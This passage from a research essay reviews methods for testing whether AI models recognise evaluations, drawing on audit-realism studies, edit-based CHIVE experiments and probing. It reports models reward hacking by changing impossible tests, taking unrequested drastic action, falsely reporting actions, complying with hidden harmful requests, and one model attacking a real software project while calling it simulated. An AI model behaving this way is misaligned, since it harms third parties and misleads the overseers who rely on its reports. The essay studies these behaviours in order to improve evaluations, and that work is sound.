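When the judge's catch rate c and false-alarm rate f are the same for both versions, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by (c − f). This is too small, but it has the right sign if the judge is better than guessing. When c or f differs between versions, the reported difference may be entirely false. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs on both versions. The judge wrongly flags 2% of honest runs on each, but it catches 95% of the cheating on short, tidy originals and 70% on long, untidy rewrites. It then reports cheating rates of 20.6% and 15.6%, a drop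 of 5 points, even though the true rate is unchanged. People therefore need to label a sample of responses to each version, and the study should report the judge's errors separately for the two.

The judge of behaviour must also be independent of the detector. If a detector reads the whole conversation, including the response, then a response in which the model cheats may make the conversation look staged. The score will then correlate with the behaviour even if the model never noticed a test. Scoring only the input avoids this, but that is difficult in long agent tasks because each new input depends on what the model has just done.

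### Real codebases in staged coding tasks

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether more realistic audits change how often a model cheats. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model (the auditor) sets up a scenario and plays the user and the computer environment for the model under study (the target). An auditor that has to invent an entire codebase may leave signs that the codebase is fake, so Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

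In all five scenarios, the user asked the target to debug code without changing the tests. The code contained a real bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass. A target that changed that test anyway was reward hacking, meaning it made the task look complete without doing it properly.

Their detector was the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge ranks an audit transcript as more realistic than a real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would produce a win rate of 50%. The real transcripts were 25 of the first author's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

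With ten audits per scenario, or 50 per condition, the library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not hack significantly more or less often. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the hacking rate rose slightly, with large error bars. They call the work preliminary and warn that results may vary wildly with the target, the task and the degree of realism. For example, a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test.

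Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, the judge of realism and the judge of hacking, so a blind spot in that model could affect every part of the result. Kissane and colleagues checked whether the target's behaviour influenced the realism judge. They ran ten audits of one scenario with Sonnet 4.5 as the target and ten with DeepSeek v3.2, and the choice of target made little difference to the win rate.

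The auditor's instructions could have distorted the comparison of hacking rates. The auditor had to try other phrasings if the target behaved well, and stop once the target had hacked. The result therefore depends on how many attempts the auditor made as well as on the target. In five independent attempts, a target that hacks 20% of the time would hack at least once with 67% probability, compared with 83% for a target that hacks 30% of the time. With 15 attempts, the probabilities would be 96% and more than 99%, so the difference between the targets would almost disappear.

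The hacking judge also had instructions to ignore cases where the user had pressured the target to make the tests pass. In a closely related scenario, the realism judge cited artificial pressure as a sign of a test less often when the auditor had the library. If the same was true here, the hacking judge may have excluded more cases from the ordinary audits than from the realistic ones.

### What a null result needs

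A difference that is not statistically significant may be zero, or it may be too small for the study to detect. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 had hacked in half of its audits. Even if all 50 audits in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 points either way. But the audits came from only five scenarios, with ten runs of each per condition, which gives a standard error of 12.6 points using the values of τ and v in the table above. Because five differences also give a poor estimate of their own spread, the interval widens to about 35 points either way. This interval applies to impossible-test scenarios in general, and an estimate for just these five could be more precise.

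Before running the study, researchers should therefore choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points. They can conclude that there is no important effect only if the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. On the assumptions in the table, a study with one run per version would need about 680 prompts to narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

The edit must also have changed the property enough to affect behaviour. In the realistic coding audits, the judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs. Suppose a model hacks 40% of the time when it is at least 99% sure that the task is real, and 10% of the time otherwise. Raising its confidence from 5% to 33% would not change how often it hacks, although fully believing the task is real would raise the rate by 30 percentage points. The set-up in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) comes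 closer to the level needed, because none of the tested models could reliably tell its transcripts from real deployment.

It helps to include a positive control, an edit that should change the behaviour whether or not the model believes it is being tested. In the debugging tasks, the rewritten prompt could include the user's permission to modify the tests. If the target model then modified them no more often than on the original input, the researcher would suspect the set-up or the judge before concluding anything about realism.

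The behaviour's starting rate must also leave room for a measurable change. A model that never hacks in 25 independent runs could still have a hacking rate of up to about 11%, so a change from 1% to 5% would probably go unnoticed. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. For example, the note raised refusals on some of Jonnalagadda's tests and lowered them on others.

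### Missing the bait

A more realistic scenario may give the model fewer chances to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested two ways to make audits look less like tests, separately and together, on ten target models. In one, a classifier checked each of the auditor's actions and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten. In the other, people rewrote the seed instructions, the short descriptions from which an auditor builds a scenario. Two auditor models ran the audits and three judge models from different companies scored them, so a fault in any one model affects the results less.

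On Claude models, the classifier reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. Since the developers had revised the audits by looking for such remarks, the drop may overstate how much harder the tests were to recognise. Misbehaviour stayed at about the same rate for most targets, but several models took less drastic action on their own initiative.

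When the developers read the transcripts, they found a more mundane explanation for that decline than realism. The edits had often moved the honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave) later and surrounded it with routine material, and some models overlooked it. Suppose a model acts on 40% of the honeypots it notices. If it notices 90% in the original audits and 50% in the rewritten ones, its rate of misbehaviour falls from 36% to 20%, though its willingness to misbehave hasn't changed.

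Dropping the runs in which the model missed the honeypot would not fully solve this, because the models that find a well-hidden opportunity may search most thoroughly and may also be more inclined to act on it. A better design makes sure the model reads the same crucial information in both versions, for instance by putting it in a file the task requires.

### When the kind of misbehaviour changes

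Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found changes in behaviour and examined what they consisted of. Their method, critique refinement, adds a step before each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts a message or tool result, another copy of the target model suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and the copy chose one of the four resulting versions in a knockout tournament.

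The researchers used 149 scenarios, compared with the five debugging tasks, and ran about one audit per scenario in each condition. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how concerning the target's behaviour was.

| Target | Realism win rate | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | Rose |
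| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | Fell |

Each target judged the realism of its own audits, so the win rates can't show which model's audits were more realistic. It also chose the drafts, so part of the rise comes from selection. But the other two models, which did not choose drafts, also made fewer remarks about being tested. The change was unclear for GPT-5.5, which rarely made such remarks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute these results to changes in the audits, rather than to GPT-5.5 behaving better and the others worse when they think the situation is real. The audits had become longer, more gradual and less blatant for all four targets, which altered the opportunities to misbehave.

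In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to do this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the channels it had. It was also the model most likely to obey blunt harmful requests in the ordinary audits. The realistic audits replaced these with subtler requests, and GPT-5.5 did not comply with them.

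Sonnet 4.6 refused when the ordinary audits stated the harm openly. In the realistic audits, it often went along with harmful steps hidden in routine work for a plausible employer, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it, and in long tasks it reported actions it had not taken. It had less opportunity to make such false reports in the shorter audits.

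Most of these differences are off-target if the study is meant to measure evaluation awareness, because the requests themselves changed, as when role-play became requests for advice. Critique refinement also made the audits follow their seed instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5. Its critiques mentioned the audit's purpose in 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's, so it tended to steer the auditor away from that purpose. GPT-5.5's score still fell in audits that followed their instructions, but an audit can follow its instructions and still make a subtler request.

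A single overall score can hide opposite changes in behaviour. Suppose rewriting the inputs reduces drastic action from 12% of audits to 2% but raises compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 15%, and the two never occur together. The overall rate is 17% before and after, so a study that reported only the total would find no effect. Researchers should count each kind of behaviour separately and record how often the original and rewritten inputs gave the model an opportunity for it.

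The study also validated its behaviour score less than its measure of awareness. The researchers labelled 65 transcripts flagged for evaluation awareness. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed with people better than Petri's default judge, which scores all the qualities at once. The researchers switched judges for awareness but kept the default for concerning behaviour, because that score is meant to sum up the others.

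They also used the same amount of compute for longer audits that could back up and try again. The most concerning branch of each long audit was worse than what critique refinement produced, and less realistic. Picking a branch for its outcome is a good way to find out what a model can do, but it overestimates how often the model does it.

### Measuring recognition alone

Some studies rewrite inputs but do not measure behaviour. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* describes a preliminary project in which Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote competition maths questions as messages from a student asking for homework help, with slang and typos. Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each text came from an evaluation, with its answers averaged over five wordings of that question. It generally no longer recognised the tests and rated them almost the same as real conversations.

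The project did not test whether the model behaves differently on the original and rewritten questions, for instance by deliberately doing worse on those it recognises as a test. The author lists that as future work. The project did check whether the maths survived the rewriting, using questions from one competition, AIME, but the rewritten versions still included the standard AIME instructions by mistake. The model could have recognised the test from those instructions, so the author plans to repeat the check without them.

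The fall in recognition is only a score effect, though it is useful for choosing which rewrites to try.

### How stable is the realism win rate?

In the audit studies, a judge compares two transcripts, and Menon found that their order can change the verdict. The test used ten real conversations and ten audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about scheming against oversight. Two judges compared every audit with every conversation three times in each order, which gave 300 comparisons per scenario.

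Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one audit as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

Using both orders equally often removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't remove the noise. A judge that always chose the second transcript would give every audit a balanced win rate of 50%, however fake it looked. More generally, if position decides a share g of the comparisons and the audit wins a share w of the others, then

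balanced win rate = g/2 + (1 − g) × w

and the gap between the two orders is g. With g between 0.30 and 0.43, an audit that never won on its merits would still have a win rate of 15% to 21.5%.

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. Every audit got a lower average rating than every real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, balanced for order, Sonnet 4.5 gave the audits win rates of 28% to 45%, and Opus 4.5 gave them 4.4% to 7%. By the formula above, position can account for only part of Sonnet 4.5's figures, so seeing a second transcript seems to have made its judgments less certain in other ways. It is unclear which format is closer to what a model detects while it works, when it sees only one conversation and has not been asked to judge it.

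These results make it hard to say how realistic an audit with a win rate of 32.8% is. They don't overturn the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, because that compares two conditions under the same judge. When Menon used the same library of real code for the shutdown and scheming scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 again favoured the second transcript. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 never chose the audit, even when it was in the favoured position.

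The choice of real transcripts also matters. Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another and found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge harmful requests to be tests, even though real users had written them. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, using the library alone left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%. A 50% win rate may be unattainable for tests of extreme behaviour, because a real situation of that kind would also look like a test. A fair comparison would use equally unusual real conversations, which are hard to find.

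A study should balance the order in which judges see the original and the rewrite, and report the results for each order separately. It should use more than one judge and more than one set of real transcripts, and also report ratings of each transcript on its own. If the measures disagree about whether a rewrite is more realistic, the behaviour results can't show which measure is right.

### Telling a model that its target is real

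The studies so far tried to make a staged situation seem real. A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what can happen when an edit tells the model that the situation is real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the test, while referring to the people involved as simulated. If the model attacked because it believed they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

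In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

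After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 edits the model attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That last edit works as a positive control. It shows that the model was reading the summary and that the replay could register a large drop in attacks, so an insensitive measurement doesn't explain the null result for the other 16 edits. It is still hard to say which belief the edits changed. A researcher who used the model's answers as a detector would conclude that the edits had convinced it, even though Mythos 5 often reasoned while working on the task that the maintainer was simulated. Its grounds did not support that conclusion. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants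 as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants.

The model may therefore have attacked despite believing that the target was real, or it may have held that belief only when somebody asked. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the second, which they call motivated reasoning: the model tends towards conclusions that let it continue its task. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify because they infer it from the model's own reasoning and answers. Either way, asking a model what it believes is not enough to show that an edit has changed the belief it acts on.

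The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The researchers excluded an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, from the replays because it recognised the simulation so often that they couldn't interpret its behaviour.

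All of these replays start from one incident, so running more of them still samples only one situation. The results also depend on where the replay starts. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

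Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3%, but it and other recent Claude models suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned this in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so this result is weak evidence that it would hold back where an attack was easier.

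## Checking predictions against measured effects of edits

A study that measures a model's behaviour on the original and rewritten versions of many prompts can use the same data to test its detector. If the detector's score reflects something the model responds to, the score should usually change more for edits that changed the model's behaviour than for edits that didn't.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether methods for explaining classifiers could predict the measured effects of edits. Crowd workers edited restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the food or the service, became better or worse or went unmentioned, which turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Each method had to predict the classifier's output on the edited review minus its output on the original. Most could not beat a simple baseline that used the classifier's output on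 a different review with the same aspect ratings in place of its output on the edited one. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human edits with texts that a language model generates from an explicit causal model, and also found that explanation methods had much room for improvement.

Both benchmarks fix the concepts in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts until it found a cause. They call this procedure Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits (CHIVE).

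### From an odd response to a tested cause

CHIVE has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. The main test used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour.
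3. **Investigation.** An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses to each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the question to every response.
4. **Verification.** A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations with an average of at least 8.

The question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour after seeing the results. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in model fees.

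In one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain an animation script with a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product runs from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it treated max as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

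| Edit | Responses with the error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename both parameters a and b | 3% | −83 |
| Rename only max | 17% | −70 |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | −43 |
| Rename the parameters upper and lower | 57% | −30 |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | −13 |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |

Names that suggest a range seem to cause the error, which is most common when both names suggest one. The rest of the script made almost no difference.

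Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answer. They don't use the agent's written explanation for this, because it may be incomplete or partly wrong.

### Thirty responses and a missing middle

Each investigation supplies up to four claims for the test. A claim describes an edit and predicts that it will change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims in between. In the example, the claim about renaming both parameters counts as true, the one about adding the comment counts as false, and the one about asking for bugs is left out. The false claims come from ideas that the agent thought worth testing, so a predictor can't reject them just for being implausible.

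The gap protects the labels from sampling error. If the behaviour's true rates before and after an edit are p₀ and p₁, the standard error of the measured change is

SE = √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / 30]

This is largest, at 12.9 points, when both rates are 50%. For the renamed parameters it is about 7 points, small compared with a change of 83. The next table gives the approximate chance of each outcome for three possible true effects.

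| True rates | Labelled true | Left out | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 0.01% | 25% | 75% |
| 65% → 35% | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% → 20% | 87% | 13% | almost 0% |

With a single cut-off at 30 points, the label in the middle row would be close to random. The number of responses also matters. Karvonen and colleagues used only 10 per version for their cheaper training data. With so few responses and a true rate of 50%, an edit that has no effect would appear to change the rate by 50 points or more about 4% of the time.

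Leaving out edits with intermediate effects also makes the test easier. Suppose a tool's estimates of the effects have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 30 points. It would rank an edit worth 60 points above one worth 5 about 90% of the time, but one worth 35 above one worth 25 only 59% of the time. A high AUROC on the clear cases therefore does not show that a tool can detect modest effects. The rule also excludes much of the evidence about less common behaviours, since even eliminating a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time is only a 30-point effect, below the 50-point threshold.

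Three filters that rely on language models then remove claims that would be hard to interpret. The first, which removes the most, drops behaviours without a concrete cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. The second uses an agent to recreate each edit from its description and check that the effect recurs, which guards against effects that depend on exact wording. The third removes confounded edits, which change several things at once. The second and third filters each keep about 90% of the claims they check. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the labels reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

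### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict the effects of edits. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation, the behaviour, its original rate and a description of the edit, and gave a probability that the claim was true. It did this with no tool, and again with up to five calls to one of three tools:

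- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** produces a written description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks activations down into features, each with a short description.

None of them helped. The table gives AUROCs on the Gemma claims, including repeats with two other predictors.

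| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

With 1,294 claims, an AUROC near 0.81 has a standard error of roughly 0.012, so the test could have missed a very small benefit but not a large one. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for the unfiltered claims. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens didn't help either.

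The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely described one as causing the other. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones. These hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

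Some descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had found that the name appeared only in that setting.

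These tools had helped in earlier tests, where auditors looked for a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that after such training, the activations often contain traces of something absent from the prompt, which makes the quirk stand out. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

A model's reasoning can also leave out the cause of its choice. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. Moving the show from the start of the list to the end reduced this to 4 of 30. The AUROC from the conversation alone was 0.87 with visible reasoning and 0.81 without it, so reasoning may still help on average, although the two sets of claims differed. The tools did not improve on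 the conversation alone in either case.

#### What the test leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They ruled out steering, which changes activations, because it would come close to running the experiment whose result is being predicted. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a score is achievable. Better tools, or tools that examine a model's weights, might score higher.

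A simple edit can isolate the causes of the selected behaviours, so anyone who can run the model can test those causes directly. Developers need these tools more when no clean edit exists. In a comment on the study's forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that avoids causing serious harm because it suspects a test, without saying so. A convincing real-life version of that situation may be very hard to write. The researcher considers CHIVE a fair test of the tools, but not a test of the strongest case for them. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence until the tools do better on checkable cases.

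### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. After giving a response, each model had to say whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour.

Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on simulated audits instead of WildChat. Their AUROCs came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's on every set. On the unfiltered claims they did better than Opus by 0.015 and 0.033, mainly where the cause was vague.

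The training also helped with a task it had not included. The prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer to an exam question, and the model has to judge whether removing the hint would change its response. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes. On questions where the hint was the user's moral opinion, training cut its false-alarm rate from 100% to 9%, and it still identified 82% of the cases where the hint mattered. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still rarely answered yes, identifying only 11% of those where the hint mattered.

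A model might succeed at this task through privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the training seems to have taught general facts about how the target behaves.

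*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Qwen3.6-27B was trained to answer questions about its own behaviour, partly with CHIVE edits. For each edit, the model predicted the rate p after the edit and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y was the measured rate, so edits with moderate effects could also be used for training. The trained model had a mean AUROC of 0.907 on five other tasks, such as recognising lies and reward hacking. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, stayed below 0.7 after the initial training on the same data.

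This is weaker evidence for privileged access than it looks, because GLM-5.3, another outside model, reached 0.828 without that training, just by reading the conversations. The two trained outsiders' scores therefore understate what an outsider can do, perhaps because the training suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because each model served as both insider and outsider, but it covers only two small models.

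### Scoring a detector in the same way

The three tools in the CHIVE test produce descriptions or lists of features, and have no threshold for flagging a target property. Their failure does not show that a probe for evaluation awareness would fail, but the same design can test such a probe. For each edit, the researcher calculates the change in the detector's score, Δs, and the change in the behaviour's rate, Δy, then checks whether Δs separates edits with a large Δy from those with almost none. The researcher should also predict the direction of the effect, for example that omissions will rise as the prompt looks less like a test.

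Suppose that six edits to the factory prompt give these invented results:

| Edit | Fall in test score | Rise in omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the headings | 0.40 | 1 point |
| Shorten the sentences | 0.15 | 2 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.02 | 0 points |
| Replace the neat dilemma with untidy details | 0.10 | 20 points |
| Cut the line about the workers | 0.01 | 18 points |
| Recast the prompt as a chat message | 0.50 | 25 points |

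Three edits had an effect and three had practically none, which makes nine pairs with one edit of each kind. The detector's score fell further for the effective edit in four of these pairs, so the AUROC is 4/9, or 0.44. The detector would be a poor guide to which edits change this model's behaviour.

That doesn't necessarily make it a poor detector of resemblance to a test. Cutting the line about the workers changes the task, so a good detector's score shouldn't change. Without that edit, the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. If the model behaves the same whether or not a prompt looks like a test, even a perfect detector will predict the effects of edits no better than chance. The researcher should therefore report the results separately for edits that didn't change the task.

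A high AUROC could also just reflect the size of the edits, so the collection should include large edits that keep the property and small ones that remove it. The edits should be written and selected without using the detector's score.

#### The text-only baseline

The detector also has to be compared with a careful reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a suitable comparison for explanations. A predictor P sees the original input x, the model's response y and the edited input x′, first without an explanation e and then with it:

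prediction 1 = P(x, y, x′)

prediction 2 = P(x, y, e, x′)

For a detector, e would be its scores for the two inputs. The uplift is the AUROC of the second set of predictions minus that of the first. If a language model can predict the effects from the text and the scores add nothing, the scores are not evidence of a hidden state that only the detector can detect. The detector may still be useful because it takes less compute to run. A simpler baseline that uses only the change in length and the share of words changed would show how well the size of the edits predicts the effects.

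#### Enough runs and enough edits

Noise in the measured behaviour limits how well any detector can do. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurements have a standard error of 12.9, even a detector whose score changed in exact proportion to the true effect would have a correlation of only

20 / √(20² + 12.9²) = 0.84

with the measured effects. The number of edits matters as well. With 200 effective and 200 ineffective edits from separate prompts, an uninformative detector's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so a result of 0.55 could easily be luck.

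Calling an edit ineffective, like reporting any null result, requires evidence that the effect is small. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* applied this rule to numerical estimates, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. Each edit added a note about irrelevant stakes, for example, that a high estimate would trigger a donation to a bad cause. By definition, half the estimates made without the note lie above their median. The study labelled a note as having no effect only if a statistical test showed that between 35% and 65% of the estimates made with it were above that median, and discarded unclear cases.

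#### Data that nearly exist

A probe that can separate tests from real use may not predict how a model behaves on each prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared probe scores on 1,000 prompts with how much the models' responses mentioned being tested, and found that the score did not necessarily predict those mentions. The paper made this comparison across different prompts and did not use changes in score after an edit.

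Xiong and colleagues came closer by relating the rise in each item's probe score to changes in its responses. But they kept the original prompt whenever no rewrite raised the score, so they had no edits that lowered it. They also had no text-only baseline. And they counted changes from deceptive to honest or to a refusal, but not changes the other way, so random variation between responses could look like an effect.

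Their procedure nevertheless produced much of what a better test would need. It generated seven rewrites for each of 371 items, or 2,597 in all, but the researchers ran the models on at most one per item. Running the models several times on all seven would show whether an item's higher-scoring rewrites also produced more honest responses. All rewrites of an item share the same original, rewriter and instructions, so these could not explain differences in honesty between their responses, though a change of task still could.

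## Changing the feature inside the model

A researcher with an open model can keep the prompt fixed and change the activations along the direction that a probe uses. If the model's behaviour changes, something later in the network depends on that direction. The probe's accuracy can't show this, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

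Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from a network trained on this set with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. When the networks started with random representations instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still about equal and above chance.

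Gemma-2-9B-Instruct shows a similar gap. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the model had to judge whether it was under developer oversight, and one way of rewriting the prompts lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original prompts had an AUROC of 0.991 on the rewritten ones, so the activations still separated prompts with oversight from those without it when the model's answers no longer did.

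In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property of words from BERT's last layer, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

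| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

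A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information from BERT didn't lower its accuracy at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it by 32 points, far more than the random control did. The last row shows why the control is needed. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them would severely damage its predictions whatever those dimensions contained. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left it with 4.7% accuracy, so that test gave no evidence that BERT used the relations.

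A null result at one layer doesn't show that the model never uses a property, either. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase starts at layers 5 and 7 did some harm, so the model may use that information before the last layer. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the property.

### Steering and removal

Let h be a token's activations at some layer and v the probe's direction, with length 1. A researcher can add the direction or take it out:

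steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the earlier two-number example, v is (1, 0) and real prompts average (1, 1). Steering with α = −1.5 moves an input at (2.5, 7) to (1, 7), which scores the same as the average real prompt. Removing the direction instead moves the input to (0, 7), which scores lower, so removal is not the same as making a prompt look real.

The researcher applies the change while the model processes the prompt, writes its response, or both. With Y(x, α) for the rate of a behaviour on prompt x at strength α,

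steering effect = average of Y(x, α) − Y(x, 0)

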